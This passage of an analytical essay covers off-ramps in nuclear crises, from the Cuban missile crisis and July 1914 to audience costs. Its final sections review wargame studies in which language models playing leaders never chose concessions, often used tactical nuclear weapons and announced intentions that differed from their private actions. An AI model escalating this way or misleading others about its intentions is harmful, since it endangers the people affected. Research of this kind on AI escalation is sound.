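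After the ExComm meeting, Kennedy and eight advisers agreed, at Rusk's suggestion, to tell Moscow privately that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. Robert Kennedy delivered the message to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Justice Department that night. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that Robert Kennedy said the withdrawal would take four to five months and that the president "can't say anything public" about it. Bundy later recalled that any Soviet mention of the assurance would cancel it. Khrushchev could therefore use it to persuade his colleagues, but could not boast of it abroad.

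In the same conversation, Robert Kennedy warned that American planes would soon have to return fire, that the government was prepared to bomb the missile bases, and that the Soviets would then surely respond somewhere in Europe. He asked for an answer the next day, but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". His own account is harsher. *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (Kennedy, 1962) records him telling Dobrynin that "if they did not remove those bases then we would remove them".

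The two men's records also conflict over Turkey. In his memo, Robert Kennedy says that he ruled out any quid pro quo. Somebody crossed out by hand a sentence adding that the matter could be resolved in four or five months. Two days after the men met, Dobrynin brought Kennedy a letter in which Khrushchev put the understanding in writing, and Kennedy returned it on October 30. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reports that Kennedy confirmed the understanding but feared that such a document could ruin his political career. In the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Kennedy instead says he repeated that there could never be a deal.

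Dobrynin's version is more convincing. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, edited *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous book about the crisis. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Sorensen admitted that the diary on which it was based had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, and that he had cut this. The National Security Archive prints his admission next to the competing accounts of the meeting. The United States removed the Jupiters from Turkey in April 1963, roughly on the schedule Dobrynin had reported.

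On October 28 Khrushchev told the Soviet leadership that there was an order to retaliate if the Americans attacked, and then that "we agree to dismantle the missile installations", according to *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union. Radio Moscow broadcast the decision the same day. Washington and Moscow kept arguing over inspections and over Soviet bombers in Cuba until November 20, according to the Wilson Center. Kennedy had said a month earlier that he could accept those bombers, so he asked for more once Khrushchev had started to retreat. Neither Cuba nor Turkey had a say in the bargain.

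### How the crisis came to teach firmness

The public had seen a blockade, a threat and a Soviet retreat, and the only American concession it had seen was the pledge not to invade Cuba. Alsop and Bartlett's December 1962 article opened with Rusk's remark about the moment when Soviet ships held back: "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." The journalists concluded that Khrushchev would retreat whenever the United States responded firmly to a threat to its vital interests. They also included Kennedy's warning that a showdown would not always work, but it is much less famous than Rusk's remark.

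Even the standoff at sea that Rusk described mostly did not happen. Michael Dobbs, a journalist who reconstructed the ships' movements for *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), found that the Soviet ships carrying missiles had turned back about a day before Rusk spoke and were hundreds of miles from the blockade line.

The article also portrayed Adlai Stevenson as weak. It quoted an unnamed official saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. According to the article, only Stevenson had wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones. The minutes of October 20 contradict this account. Stevenson supported the blockade and suggested giving up both the Turkish missiles and the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Kennedy sharply rejected giving up the base but was willing to discuss the missiles later. McNamara, whom the article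 praised for bringing the group together, had told the same meeting that Washington might have to give up the missiles and accept a time limit on its use of Guantánamo.

Stevenson really had proposed trading bases, including one that Kennedy would not give up, so Kornbluh's description of the article as "fake news" is a little too strong. But the article falsely implied that Kennedy had refused any such trade, when he had secretly made one a week after the meeting. Bartlett showed Kennedy the passage about Stevenson before publication, and Alsop later wrote that Kennedy edited the drafts and removed a paragraph favourable to Stevenson.

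The secrecy misled people in government too. Within hours of the settlement, Kennedy misinformed three former presidents about the Turkish missiles, according to History News Network. Johnson was not among the nine people who agreed on the secret promise, and Bundy believed that none of them ever told anyone else. Johnson became president thirteen months later, and he may well have made his decisions about Vietnam believing that Kennedy had refused the trade Johnson had suggested.

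Historians took about 27 years to establish the truth. Kornbluh writes that, in the meantime, the incomplete accounts shaped Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, one of the most influential books on how governments make foreign policy. Kornbluh argues that a generation of officials learned to rely too much on force. This is plausible but hard to prove, since American officials had many other reasons to value firmness during the Cold War.

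Governments tend to publicise their threats and hide their concessions, so an AI crisis adviser trained on written history may learn from too many crises in which toughness alone seems to have worked. That could be one source of the slant towards coercion that Panda and Reddie see in models' training text.

Kennedy drew a different lesson from the crisis. In June 1963, in *American University Commencement Address*, Kennedy (1963) told nuclear powers to avoid confrontations that leave an adversary only "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". He could not tell his listeners how much he had done to spare Khrushchev that choice. In the same speech he said that the United States would make no deal with the Soviet Union at other nations' expense, although he had secretly agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and the last of them had left that spring.

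### Exit, threat or luck

Some historians think the crisis ended mainly because Khrushchev had a way out. Kornbluh writes that diplomacy, negotiation and compromise resolved it, and the sequence of events gives his view some support. After four days, the blockade had not stopped work on the missile sites, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles only after Kennedy had offered him something in return.

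The Jupiter promise may have mattered less than this suggests. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), concluded that Khrushchev had decided to accept Kennedy's public terms before Dobrynin's report of the secret promise reached the meeting. If they are right, the promise made his decision easier to defend but did not cause it. That would support Thompson, who had said that the no-invasion pledge could be enough.

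The political scientist Alexander George gave more weight to the threat. In *Forceful Persuasion* (1991) he analysed the crisis as coercive diplomacy, which means using threats or limited force to persuade an opponent to stop or undo something without going to war. On his account, a threat works best when the demand is limited and the opponent feels some urgency, and it may need to be paired with a concession. Kennedy began with a blockade and set no deadline. The blockade stopped new missiles from arriving but did not remove those already in Cuba. On October 27 he added urgency and concessions, so Khrushchev faced a threat that gave him a reason to yield and had terms he could accept.

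There is good evidence that Khrushchev felt the threat. The archive's summary of the Soviet meeting on October 28 says he probably assumed Kennedy's patience had run out. The night before, Kennedy had called up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 personnel. The National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) notes that the call-up was necessary for an invasion and would also keep pressure on the Russians.

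But Robert Kennedy's warning to Dobrynin was an odd kind of threat. In a commentary that the National Security Archive reprints, the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein point out that a government trying to sound dangerous should play down the chance of retaliation. Robert Kennedy instead said that the Soviets would undoubtedly strike back, and he complained of people in Washington who were "itching for a fight". Lebow and Stein think he was asking for help with a danger that both governments faced. They judge that the combination succeeded where threats alone might have failed.

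Dobbs objects that both explanations give the leaders too much control. On October 27 a second U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union. American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine whose captain had a nuclear torpedo. Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down the other U-2 without Moscow's permission, while ExComm assumed that Moscow had ordered it. Soviet forces on the island also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that ExComm did not know about and that an invading army would have faced. Any of these could have started a war while both leaders were trying to avoid one. Johnson sensed the problem that evening when he objected to a plan to drop flares over the missile sites at night. He imagined "some crazy Russian captain" who might pull a trigger.

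An off-ramp can shorten the time during which someone might fire, though it cannot stop a frightened submarine captain from firing during that time. Suppose, for illustration, that each day of such a crisis carries a 3% chance of an accident that leads to war. Over two days the risk is about 6%. Over two weeks it is about 35%, because the chance of getting through all fourteen days is 0.97^14, or about 65%. Even if luck decided the outcome, a quick and acceptable settlement reduced how much luck both countries needed.

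George's account seems to fit the documents best. Khrushchev could accept because he had a way out, and he accepted that weekend rather than holding out for better terms because of the threat. Dobbs is probably right that neither would have been enough if events at sea or over Cuba had gone slightly differently.

### What ExComm did, and what one case can prove

The crisis shows that a government can get what it wants while both threatening force and offering a way out, as Kennedy did in one evening. It cannot show how often this works. Khrushchev heard the pledge and the warning almost together, so nobody can know what he would have done if he had heard only one. People also study this crisis because the world survived it. Kennedy's concession was also unusually convenient, because he gave up missiles that he already wanted to remove and that submarines could replace. A leader who could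 only offer something the country values would face a harder choice.

ExComm performed all four duties in some form, though no rule required it to. It found an off-ramp for Khrushchev, but nine people settled the final version in a separate meeting. The rest of the group left the Cabinet Room that night without knowing what the Soviet ambassador had been told.

It was weaker on de-escalatory options for its own side. Even Stevenson backed the blockade, so both plans Kennedy read on October 20 used force. The best examples came later and were mostly acts of restraint. After the U-2 was shot down, several advisers wanted to destroy an anti-aircraft site at dawn. Kennedy decided to wait for an answer from Moscow and keep the next day "clean".

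The advisers talked constantly about which options each action would rule out. Taylor used this concern to argue for striking at once, and McNamara used it to argue for waiting. They also forecast Soviet responses all day, but they used phrases such as "almost certain" instead of percentages, and some forecasts were wrong. According to Alsop and Bartlett, none of them really expected Khrushchev to give way on Sunday.

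ExComm also had time to deliberate, because the government kept the missiles' discovery secret for almost a week. In those days the advisers moved from favoring an air strike to favoring a blockade. If Kennedy had needed to decide on October 16, he would probably have bombed Cuba. A rule requiring a milder option would have been most useful on that first day, when nearly all his advisers agreed on an air strike.

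## What counts as an off-ramp

Kennedy's advisers argued for days to work out how Khrushchev could retreat, but an official reading an AI adviser's recommendation may have an hour. A line such as "they could always withdraw" would formally meet the requirement to include an off-ramp, whether or not any leader would take it. Anyone enforcing the requirement therefore needs a way to tell whether an off-ramp is one a leader might accept.

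*We Need More Off-Ramps for Nuclear Crises*, a 2025 commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute, defines off-ramps as ways for both sides to "back away from escalation while still saving face". This describes the idea well but gives a checker few specifics to test an option against, so the table sets out five stricter conditions. It applies them to the offer in the freighter example, a private message that the ship may turn for home without publicity.

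| Condition | In the freighter example |
|---|---|
| The adversary can perform it | The ship has enough fuel to get home, and its captain will obey an order to turn. |
| The adversary will notice it | The message reaches someone who can give that order before the boarding party arrives. |
| The adversary prefers it to fighting | The rival's leader would sooner lose one cargo quietly than risk a gunfight at sea. |
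| The adversary can believe that the pressure will then stop | The navy will recall its helicopter as soon as the ship turns. |
| One's own side can live with it | The government accepts that it will never show the public the missiles. |

An offer has to meet all five conditions to count as an off-ramp. A demand that a government disarm a militia it does not control fails, however generous the terms. A staff officer can find out fairly easily how much fuel the ship has and who will read the message, but judging what the rival's leader would prefer or believe is much harder.

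### Concessions, pauses, ultimatums and surrender

A concession is something one side gives up. An off-ramp may include one, such as the secret promise about the Jupiter missiles, but a navy that lets a freighter turn round gives up only the chance to seize it. A concession can also fail to provide an exit if the other side accepts it and carries on as before. The adversary may not have to concede much either. According to NBR's *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, China tends to back off when it meets firm resistance, but rarely makes genuine concessions in doing so.

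A pause lowers the danger temporarily but leaves the dispute unresolved. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) summarises a wargame workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and distinguishes reducing the intensity of a war from ceding the issue in dispute. At one point in the game, the experts playing Russia reduced the fighting only to buy time to regroup their forces. CSIS views pauses more favourably and suggests that providing one may be an off-ramp's most important function now that crises move so fast. An AI adviser can propose a pause, but if it lists the pause as the adversary's off-ramp, it should say what happens when the pause ends.

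An ultimatum is a demand with a deadline and a threat attached. It contains an off-ramp if the adversary can meet the demand and meeting it ends the threat. Asked during the 2003 invasion of Iraq what Iran should learn from the war, a senior American official answered, "Take a number." *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) cites this as a threat that offered no way to avoid the punishment, since the official did not say what Iran should do.

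Surrender means giving up the whole dispute, and sometimes power as well. As Pauly puts it, the targets of threats "do not commit suicide for fear of death", so leaders will usually fight on rather than surrender.

People also use "off-ramp" to mean an exit for their own side. Valeriano and Jensen, in *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, apply it to a cyber operation that lets a state de-escalate without losing a significant strategic advantage. Under the requirement, the operation would be a de-escalatory option, and an adviser that listed it as the off-ramp would still have to show the official an exit for the rival.

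### Face and audience costs

An off-ramp with good terms can still be hard to take because of how it looks. Face is the standing that people claim in front of others through the role they play. In *On face-work*, the sociologist Goffman (1955) distinguished defending one's own face from protecting someone else's. A host who changes the subject after a guest's blunder is protecting the guest's face. An AI adviser drafting an off-ramp has to protect a rival leader's face in the same way, even though the officials it serves may have little wish to spare that leader embarrassment.

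*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down after a public threat or show of force loses face and suffers political damage, which Fearon calls audience costs. These costs grow as the public confrontation goes on.

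A leader who backs down faces audience costs as well as the loss of whatever the dispute is about. That loss is the same whenever the leader backs down. In the freighter example, the rival loses the same cargo on Monday as on Friday, but by Friday its leader may have made three speeches about never turning back. An off-ramp that would have worked on Monday may therefore fail on Friday.

Audience costs are also useful in Fearon's model. Because a leader would suffer politically for backing down, a public threat shows the rival that the leader is serious. The danger is that both leaders may commit themselves this way before either learns how determined the other is.

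### Whether publics punish a retreat

In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) compared audience costs, the political costs of backing down after a threat, with the costs of a president's other choices, including war. They concluded that audience costs can grow so large that a president would rather fight a war the country will not win than back down. If so, a rival leader might refuse an exit that looks clearly better than defeat.

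Snyder and Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and publics cared more about whether a policy was sound than whether it matched an earlier speech. The study found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Defenders of audience cost theory reply that sensible leaders avoid bluffs their publics would punish, so history contains few examples of such punishment.

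Experiments avoid that problem, but they use imaginary crises. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatens to remove a US military base by force and then does nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if the leader had made no threat. They expected a drop of 27 points for an elected leader and 30 for a dictator, but the difference was not statistically significant. So people can see that an adversary would lose face by retreating, even one who doesn't face elections. It is less clear whether officials see this during a crisis, and Takei and colleagues mention historical work suggesting that Khrushchev paid little attention to Kennedy's domestic politics.

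This disagreement matters less for off-ramps than for Fearon's theory. Snyder and Borghard doubt that an empty threat harms a leader much in itself, but they accept that looking weak in front of a hawkish public may. On either view, the leader needs a way to explain backing down. If the public objects to the broken threat, the leader needs an excuse for not carrying it out, and if it objects to the loss, the leader needs some gain to point to.

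### Ways to lower the price

Leaders can do some of this alone, but it is easier when the opponent helps. The most direct way to help is through secrecy. In 2003 the United States and Britain negotiated privately with Libya over its nuclear programme and shared intelligence about what Libya had bought on the black market. Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, could weigh the offer without first admitting anything in public. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) recommends a similar approach to retaliation, citing a Pentagon advisory board's idea of "quiet punishment" that the adversary's leaders would recognise without it limiting their political options.

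A mediator lets a leader give way to someone other than the enemy. During the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, President Bill Clinton persuaded the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw his forces. According to CSIS, later reports suggest that Sharif had not known how dangerous the crisis had become, so Clinton may also have told him things his own side had not.

Matching concessions give a leader who backs down something to show at home. In 1911 Germany dropped its challenge to French control of Morocco and in return received land in central Africa, which it added to its colony of Cameroon. Snyder and Borghard list such concessions among the standard excuses for not carrying out a threat.

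Ambiguous wording has to come earlier, when the leader makes the threat. In the Moroccan crisis of 1905, Germany bluffed with a loosely worded threat to France. When an international conference largely sided with France the next year, Germany could drop the threat without openly breaking its word. An AI adviser can warn its own government against making threats in language that would be hard to take back.

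Finally, leaders can change how they describe their goal. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and five days later Iran attacked a US base in Iraq. Iran's supreme leader called the attack "just a slap" and said that revenge was another matter, while President Donald Trump wrote, "All is well!" Both sides could stop because Iran could say it had hit back and Trump could say that nothing much had happened. CSIS thinks Iran's accidental shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner at the height of the crisis probably also helped to calm things. It warns that claims of victory can stir up nationalism before the next conflict.

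Some explanations for backing down win more public approval than others. In *To war or not to war*, Nguyen Cao (2025) asked 1,905 Japanese voters to imagine that China had occupied part of the disputed Senkaku Islands and that their government had talked tough and then backed down. Only 21% approved when the government gave no reason. Approval rose by 21 points if the government said it would take China to an international court, 17 if it cited heavy casualties, 15 if it cited the threat of war, and 14 if it called for UN mediation. Citing the threat of Chinese economic sanctions made no measurable difference.

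Chinese respondents reacted differently in an experiment about a hypothetical conflict with Japan, reported in *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017). The results suggest that China's leaders could defuse public anger by stressing the economic costs of war, accepting UN mediation or appealing to China's peaceful identity, but that American military threats might make the public more hostile. An adviser therefore shouldn't assume that an excuse for backing down that works in one country will work in another.

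Nguyen Cao suspects that the loss of territory made the Japanese voters less forgiving. In an earlier Japanese experiment that involved no loss of territory, about 45% approved of backing down without any explanation. After the loss, only about 42% approved even with the promise of a court case, which is another reason to look for an exit early.

### When a leader accepts an exit

A simple inequality combines the terms of an exit with its effect on the leader's face. A leader accepts if

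*material value of the exit − cost of humiliation > value of holding out*

Suppose the rival's leader in the freighter example thinks that pressing on is equally likely to end in a fight, worth −90, or a successful delivery, worth +10. Pressing on is then worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40. The numbers are invented and have no natural unit, and only their order matters to the decision.

| Choice | Material value | Cost of humiliation | Total |
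|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out | – | – | −40 |
| Turn back in public for nothing | −15 | 35 | −50 |
| Turn back in return for a pledge not to attack the island | −5 | 20 | −25 |

The leader accepts the retreat only when it comes with a pledge. The pledge makes the island safer, which is worth 10, and reduces the humiliation by 15 because the leader can now claim to have protected the island. In this example, saving face is worth more than the pledge's material value.

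A recent dispute between China and Japan resembles the bare retreat. After Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about Taiwan that angered Beijing, China put economic pressure on Japan to get her government to retract them, but the government refused. The Strategist's *Beijing pressured Japan over Taiwan. It only strengthened Tokyo’s resolve* argues that backing down would have harmed Japan far more than the pressure did, by damaging its alliances, its reputation and Takaichi's standing at home.

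Threats work by lowering the value of holding out. If the leader thinks the chance of a fight is only 30%, holding out is worth 0.3 × (−90) + 0.7 × 10 = −20, and the leader would reject even the exit with a pledge. At 80%, holding out is worth −70, and the leader would accept the bare retreat. This fits Alexander George's account of Cuba, in which the threat and the exit worked together, but it doesn't settle whether offering an exit can itself weaken a threat.

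### Who would estimate the numbers

To estimate how much humiliation would matter to a rival leader, a government would have to rely on intelligence analysts and on diplomats who have met the leader, as Thompson had met Khrushchev. An AI adviser could draft a first guess for them to correct. Quite small errors in the estimate can change the answer. If the humiliation of turning back for the pledge is really 36 instead of 20, the exit is worth −41 and the leader refuses it.

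People also tend to overrate the resolve of rivals they dislike. In *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, Chubb (2026) analysed a survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries and found that those who disliked China thought it more resolute in a crisis. Dislike predicted respondents' answers about as well as their views of China's military and economic strength did. Someone who overrates a rival's resolve may stop looking for an off-ramp because they assume the rival would reject it.

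Experts' estimates can also swing this way. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey that asked specialists on the region about an imagined crisis. While the crisis was private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After the researchers added Chinese public opinion to the scenario, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those from six Indo-Pacific countries to raise their estimates of China's resolve. They may have been right to, since Fearon's theory predicts that publicity makes retreat harder. But an estimate that changes this much with one new fact should come with a wide range.

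An AI adviser could give the official the break-even point as well as a guess. In the example, the leader accepts the exit with a pledge only if its humiliation counts for less than 35. The official can then ask the ambassador whether the humiliation is likely to reach 35, which is easier to answer than exactly how high it is. Comparing two exits is easier still, because the value of holding out doesn't matter. The leader will prefer the exit with a pledge to the bare retreat as long as the leader values the pledge and it does not add to the humiliation.

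### The ultimatum of July 1914

On July 23, 1914, less than a month after a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia ten demands and gave it 48 hours to accept. Most ministers in Vienna had already agreed to make the terms so harsh that Serbia would almost certainly refuse, which would open the way to war. Serbia accepted most of the demands but would not let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on its soil. The Austro-Hungarian envoy broke off relations as soon as he read the reply, and Vienna declared war on July 28.

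The ultimatum fails as an off-ramp because Vienna did not want Serbia to accept it, and one's own side must be able to live with the outcome. Serbia also had little reason to believe that accepting would end the pressure. In other respects the ultimatum resembles an off-ramp, since Serbia was almost certain to notice it, could have carried out the demands, and came close to accepting them all. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, read the Serbian reply on the morning of July 28 and noted that it removed every reason for war.

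This was an extreme case, but Snyder and Borghard cite earlier research on crises that found leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always decided to fight if the other side refused. Some of these leaders used the diplomacy to justify an attack.

A checker who read only the ten demands could miss the problem. Requiring every off-ramp to include a sentence beginning "If they accept, we will ..." would help. An AI adviser may not know that its government privately wants a war, so an official with authority should have to confirm that sentence in writing. The official could still lie, but there would be a written record of it.

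### A sincere offer that the adversary does not believe

A government can also make an honest offer that nobody trusts. Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma: the steps that make a government's threat believable also make its promise of restraint harder to believe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* similarly argues that power strengthens a state's threats but undermines its assurances unless the state has a reputation for restraint.

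South Africa in the 1980s shows how this can happen. Foreign governments were pressing it to end apartheid and to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Its leaders concluded that giving up the weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because the dispute over apartheid would remain. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, but Congress then passed comprehensive sanctions over apartheid. Congress had good reason to do so, and the administration may have been sincere about the nuclear offer, but the administration could not promise relief that partly depended on Congress.

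In the freighter example, suppose that turning back and then seeing the island attacked anyway would be worth −70 to the rival's leader. If *p* is the probability that the leader gives to the pledge being honest, the exit is worth −25*p* − 70(1 − *p*), which is better than −40 only if *p* is above two-thirds. A leader who gives the pledge a 50% chance of being honest values the exit at −47.5 and refuses it, even if the government is sincere.

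This offer does not yet meet the five conditions for an off-ramp. Even if the government is telling the truth, the rival's leader can act only on what he believes. Unlike the 1914 ultimatum, the offer can be repaired, for example by making the pledge public. Takei, in separate work on peace pledges, discusses how a state's promises can be more believable when breaking them would damage its reputation. Secrecy makes promises less believable, so an exit kept secret to save the rival's face may be harder for him to trust. Kennedy got around this problem by making one promise in public and another in private.

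Pauly suggests three other repairs. A government can separate its demand from other disputes, so that giving way on one issue brings some relief. It can show that it controls allies or legislators who might punish the target even if it complies. It can also disclose what it already knows about the target's offences, so that the target need not fear that complying will expose new ones and bring new demands. The United States and Britain kept potential spoilers out of their talks with Libya and shared what they knew, and Qaddafi gave up his weapons programme. Eight years later, American and British air power helped overthrow him, which gives later leaders a reason to doubt similar offers.

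Officials seem to find threats easier to write than assurances. Pauly counted both in the US national security strategies published since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. An AI adviser should therefore draft the assurance in full. In the freighter case, it could write that the government already knows about the missiles, that it will make no further demands if the ship turns back, and that its allies have agreed to let the ship pass.

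## Whether AI models propose and choose off-ramps

A rule can require an AI adviser to include an offer like the one to the freighter, but the underlying model still has to generate one. Researchers have tested models in simulated crises, mostly by having them play the leaders instead of advising them. This is a harder test than the requirement sets, since an adviser only has to include an off-ramp, not choose it. But a model that never picks a peaceful option as leader will probably rank such options low as an adviser.

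### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn had three steps:

1. **Reflect.** The model assessed the situation, the rival's honesty and its own ability to judge such things.
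2. **Forecast.** It predicted the rival's next action and said how confident it was.
3. **Decide.** It announced an intention to the rival and privately chose an action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

The models chose from a menu of 30 actions. Payne numbered these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres, but the models saw only the descriptions. Eight actions had negative numbers and involved some kind of concession. The mildest was a symbolic gesture of restraint, and the next was to cease military activities and propose a ceasefire. The action numbered zero, "Return to Start Line", sent all forces back to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 actions put pressure on the rival, starting with formal protests.

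No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The models chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times, which was 6.9% of their choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents made an already extreme choice worse.

The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never made a concession. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and offers two explanations. Training may teach models to escalate but not to yield, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

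### A game that punished concessions

The rules of the game are another possible explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game. A model that proposed a ceasefire would therefore lose territory unless its rival conceded at least as much on the same turn. The sides also could not end the game by agreement.

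Payne's instructions also discouraged concessions, so a model that treated concessions as ruinous was partly repeating its instructions. In one scenario, allies had warned that they would reconsider their commitments if the leader backed down. In another, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

GPT-5.2 gained little from restraint. In games without a deadline it usually held back, and it lost all four against other models. When it played itself, both sides held back for the full 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Under the game's rules, the side that had lost a little territory was still defeated, although most governments would be relieved if a real crisis ended that way.

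The menu also tested something narrower than off-ramps, because none of its actions offered the rival a way out, such as "we will halt if you do". Its eight concessions were de-escalatory options for the player's own side, and six of them meant surrendering or pulling back troops. A model could have offered the rival a way out in its public statements, but Payne's analysis of those statements concentrates on threats. He counted 285 conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 of them.

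The experiment is therefore good evidence that these three models would not volunteer a concession in a game that rewarded force, but much weaker evidence about whether they could write an acceptable exit for a rival. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding.

The result is still relevant despite the unfair rules, because officials in a real crisis often believe that backing down would be disastrous, and they may tell the AI adviser so. Their request could then look a lot like one of Payne's scenarios.

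### Forecasts that failed near deadlines

The forecasting step resembles the duty to state the expected adversary response. On average, Claude's forecasts missed the rival's actual move by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2's forecasts tended to underestimate the rival's aggression and Gemini's tended to overestimate it, while Claude's errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

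These averages are hard to interpret because Payne spaced the actions unevenly. Near the bottom of the scale, 87 points separate a formal protest from deep strikes on the rival's territory. Higher up, the single step from a first tactical nuclear strike to a nuclear attack on a homeland military base covers 125 points. An 85-point error could therefore mean missing the outbreak of a war or being off by less than one step.

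The largest errors are easier to judge. Between 6% and 11% of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low, and some of the worst came near deadlines. In 12 of the games, play stopped at a fixed turn and the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in these games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of them, compared with 17% of its games without a deadline, and its rivals did not see the change coming:

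| Game | What the rival expected from GPT-5.2 | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Against Claude, one turn before the deadline | A nuclear demonstration (250) | A threat to destroy major cities (850) |
| Against Gemini, in a fight for the regime's survival | An all-out conventional effort (100) | Multiple tactical nuclear strikes (725) |
| Against Gemini, with both sides fearing a first strike | A nuclear threat against its forces (350) | A final warning before a strategic strike (950) |

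All three forecasts were at least 600 points too low. In the last two games, an accident then turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war.

Claude was close to winning its game and had taken an earlier unfulfilled threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". But a player about to lose everything at the deadline has little reason to hold back. Claude would have done better to look for an off-ramp that would make its rival stop. An adviser that mistakes desperation for weakness will see no need to offer one, even though a desperate adversary needs it most.

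Gemini came closer to identifying the danger. It wrote in its reasoning that GPT-5.2's pattern of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only another threat. An official who saw only the forecast would have missed the warning.

### Telling a model to think about de-escalation

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* comes closest to testing the requirement itself. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter adapted a wargame from *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) and tried to make a model less aggressive by changing its instructions.

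In that wargame, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country. Each day in the game, every copy chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks and trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another model then described the results before the next day began. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started the game from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

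None of the five models showed statistically significant de-escalation across the simulations. All of them tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. Some chose a full nuclear attack to de-escalate a conflict. A rule that requires a de-escalatory option therefore has to define "de-escalatory," because a model might otherwise offer a nuclear strike as one.

Elbaum and Panter used only the neutral starting point and Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to be hard to restrain because its developer had done little to train it to avoid harmful answers. Before the model chose its actions, they had it write down its private thoughts in under 250 words, using one of two instructions. In the general version, they asked it how to "balance objectives while reducing the chances of unintended and undesired adversary responses". In the specific version, they asked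 it about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk".

They also tried adding a short summary of research on escalation, and lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. They ran each version ten times. They scored a de-escalatory action as −2 and a nuclear one as up to 60, so higher scores are worse.

| Version | Mean escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
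| Default instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Research summary added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Told to think about aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |
| Default instructions, temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Default instructions, temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

Asking explicitly about de-escalation worked about twice as well as asking about risk in general. This supports making the de-escalatory option a separate requirement, since an adviser told only to "consider the risks" might not propose a peaceful alternative. The research summary had little effect, so giving the model a task seems to have helped more than giving it information.

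The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, but these were already rare. The default model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each run, or about six across all ten runs. Escalation still built up under the instruction. The average score on the last of the game's 14 days was 6.5, compared with 11.1 under the default instructions.

The experiment is hard to apply to a real adviser because Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A country that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. Before adopting such an instruction, a government would want to know what the countries gave up through restraint.

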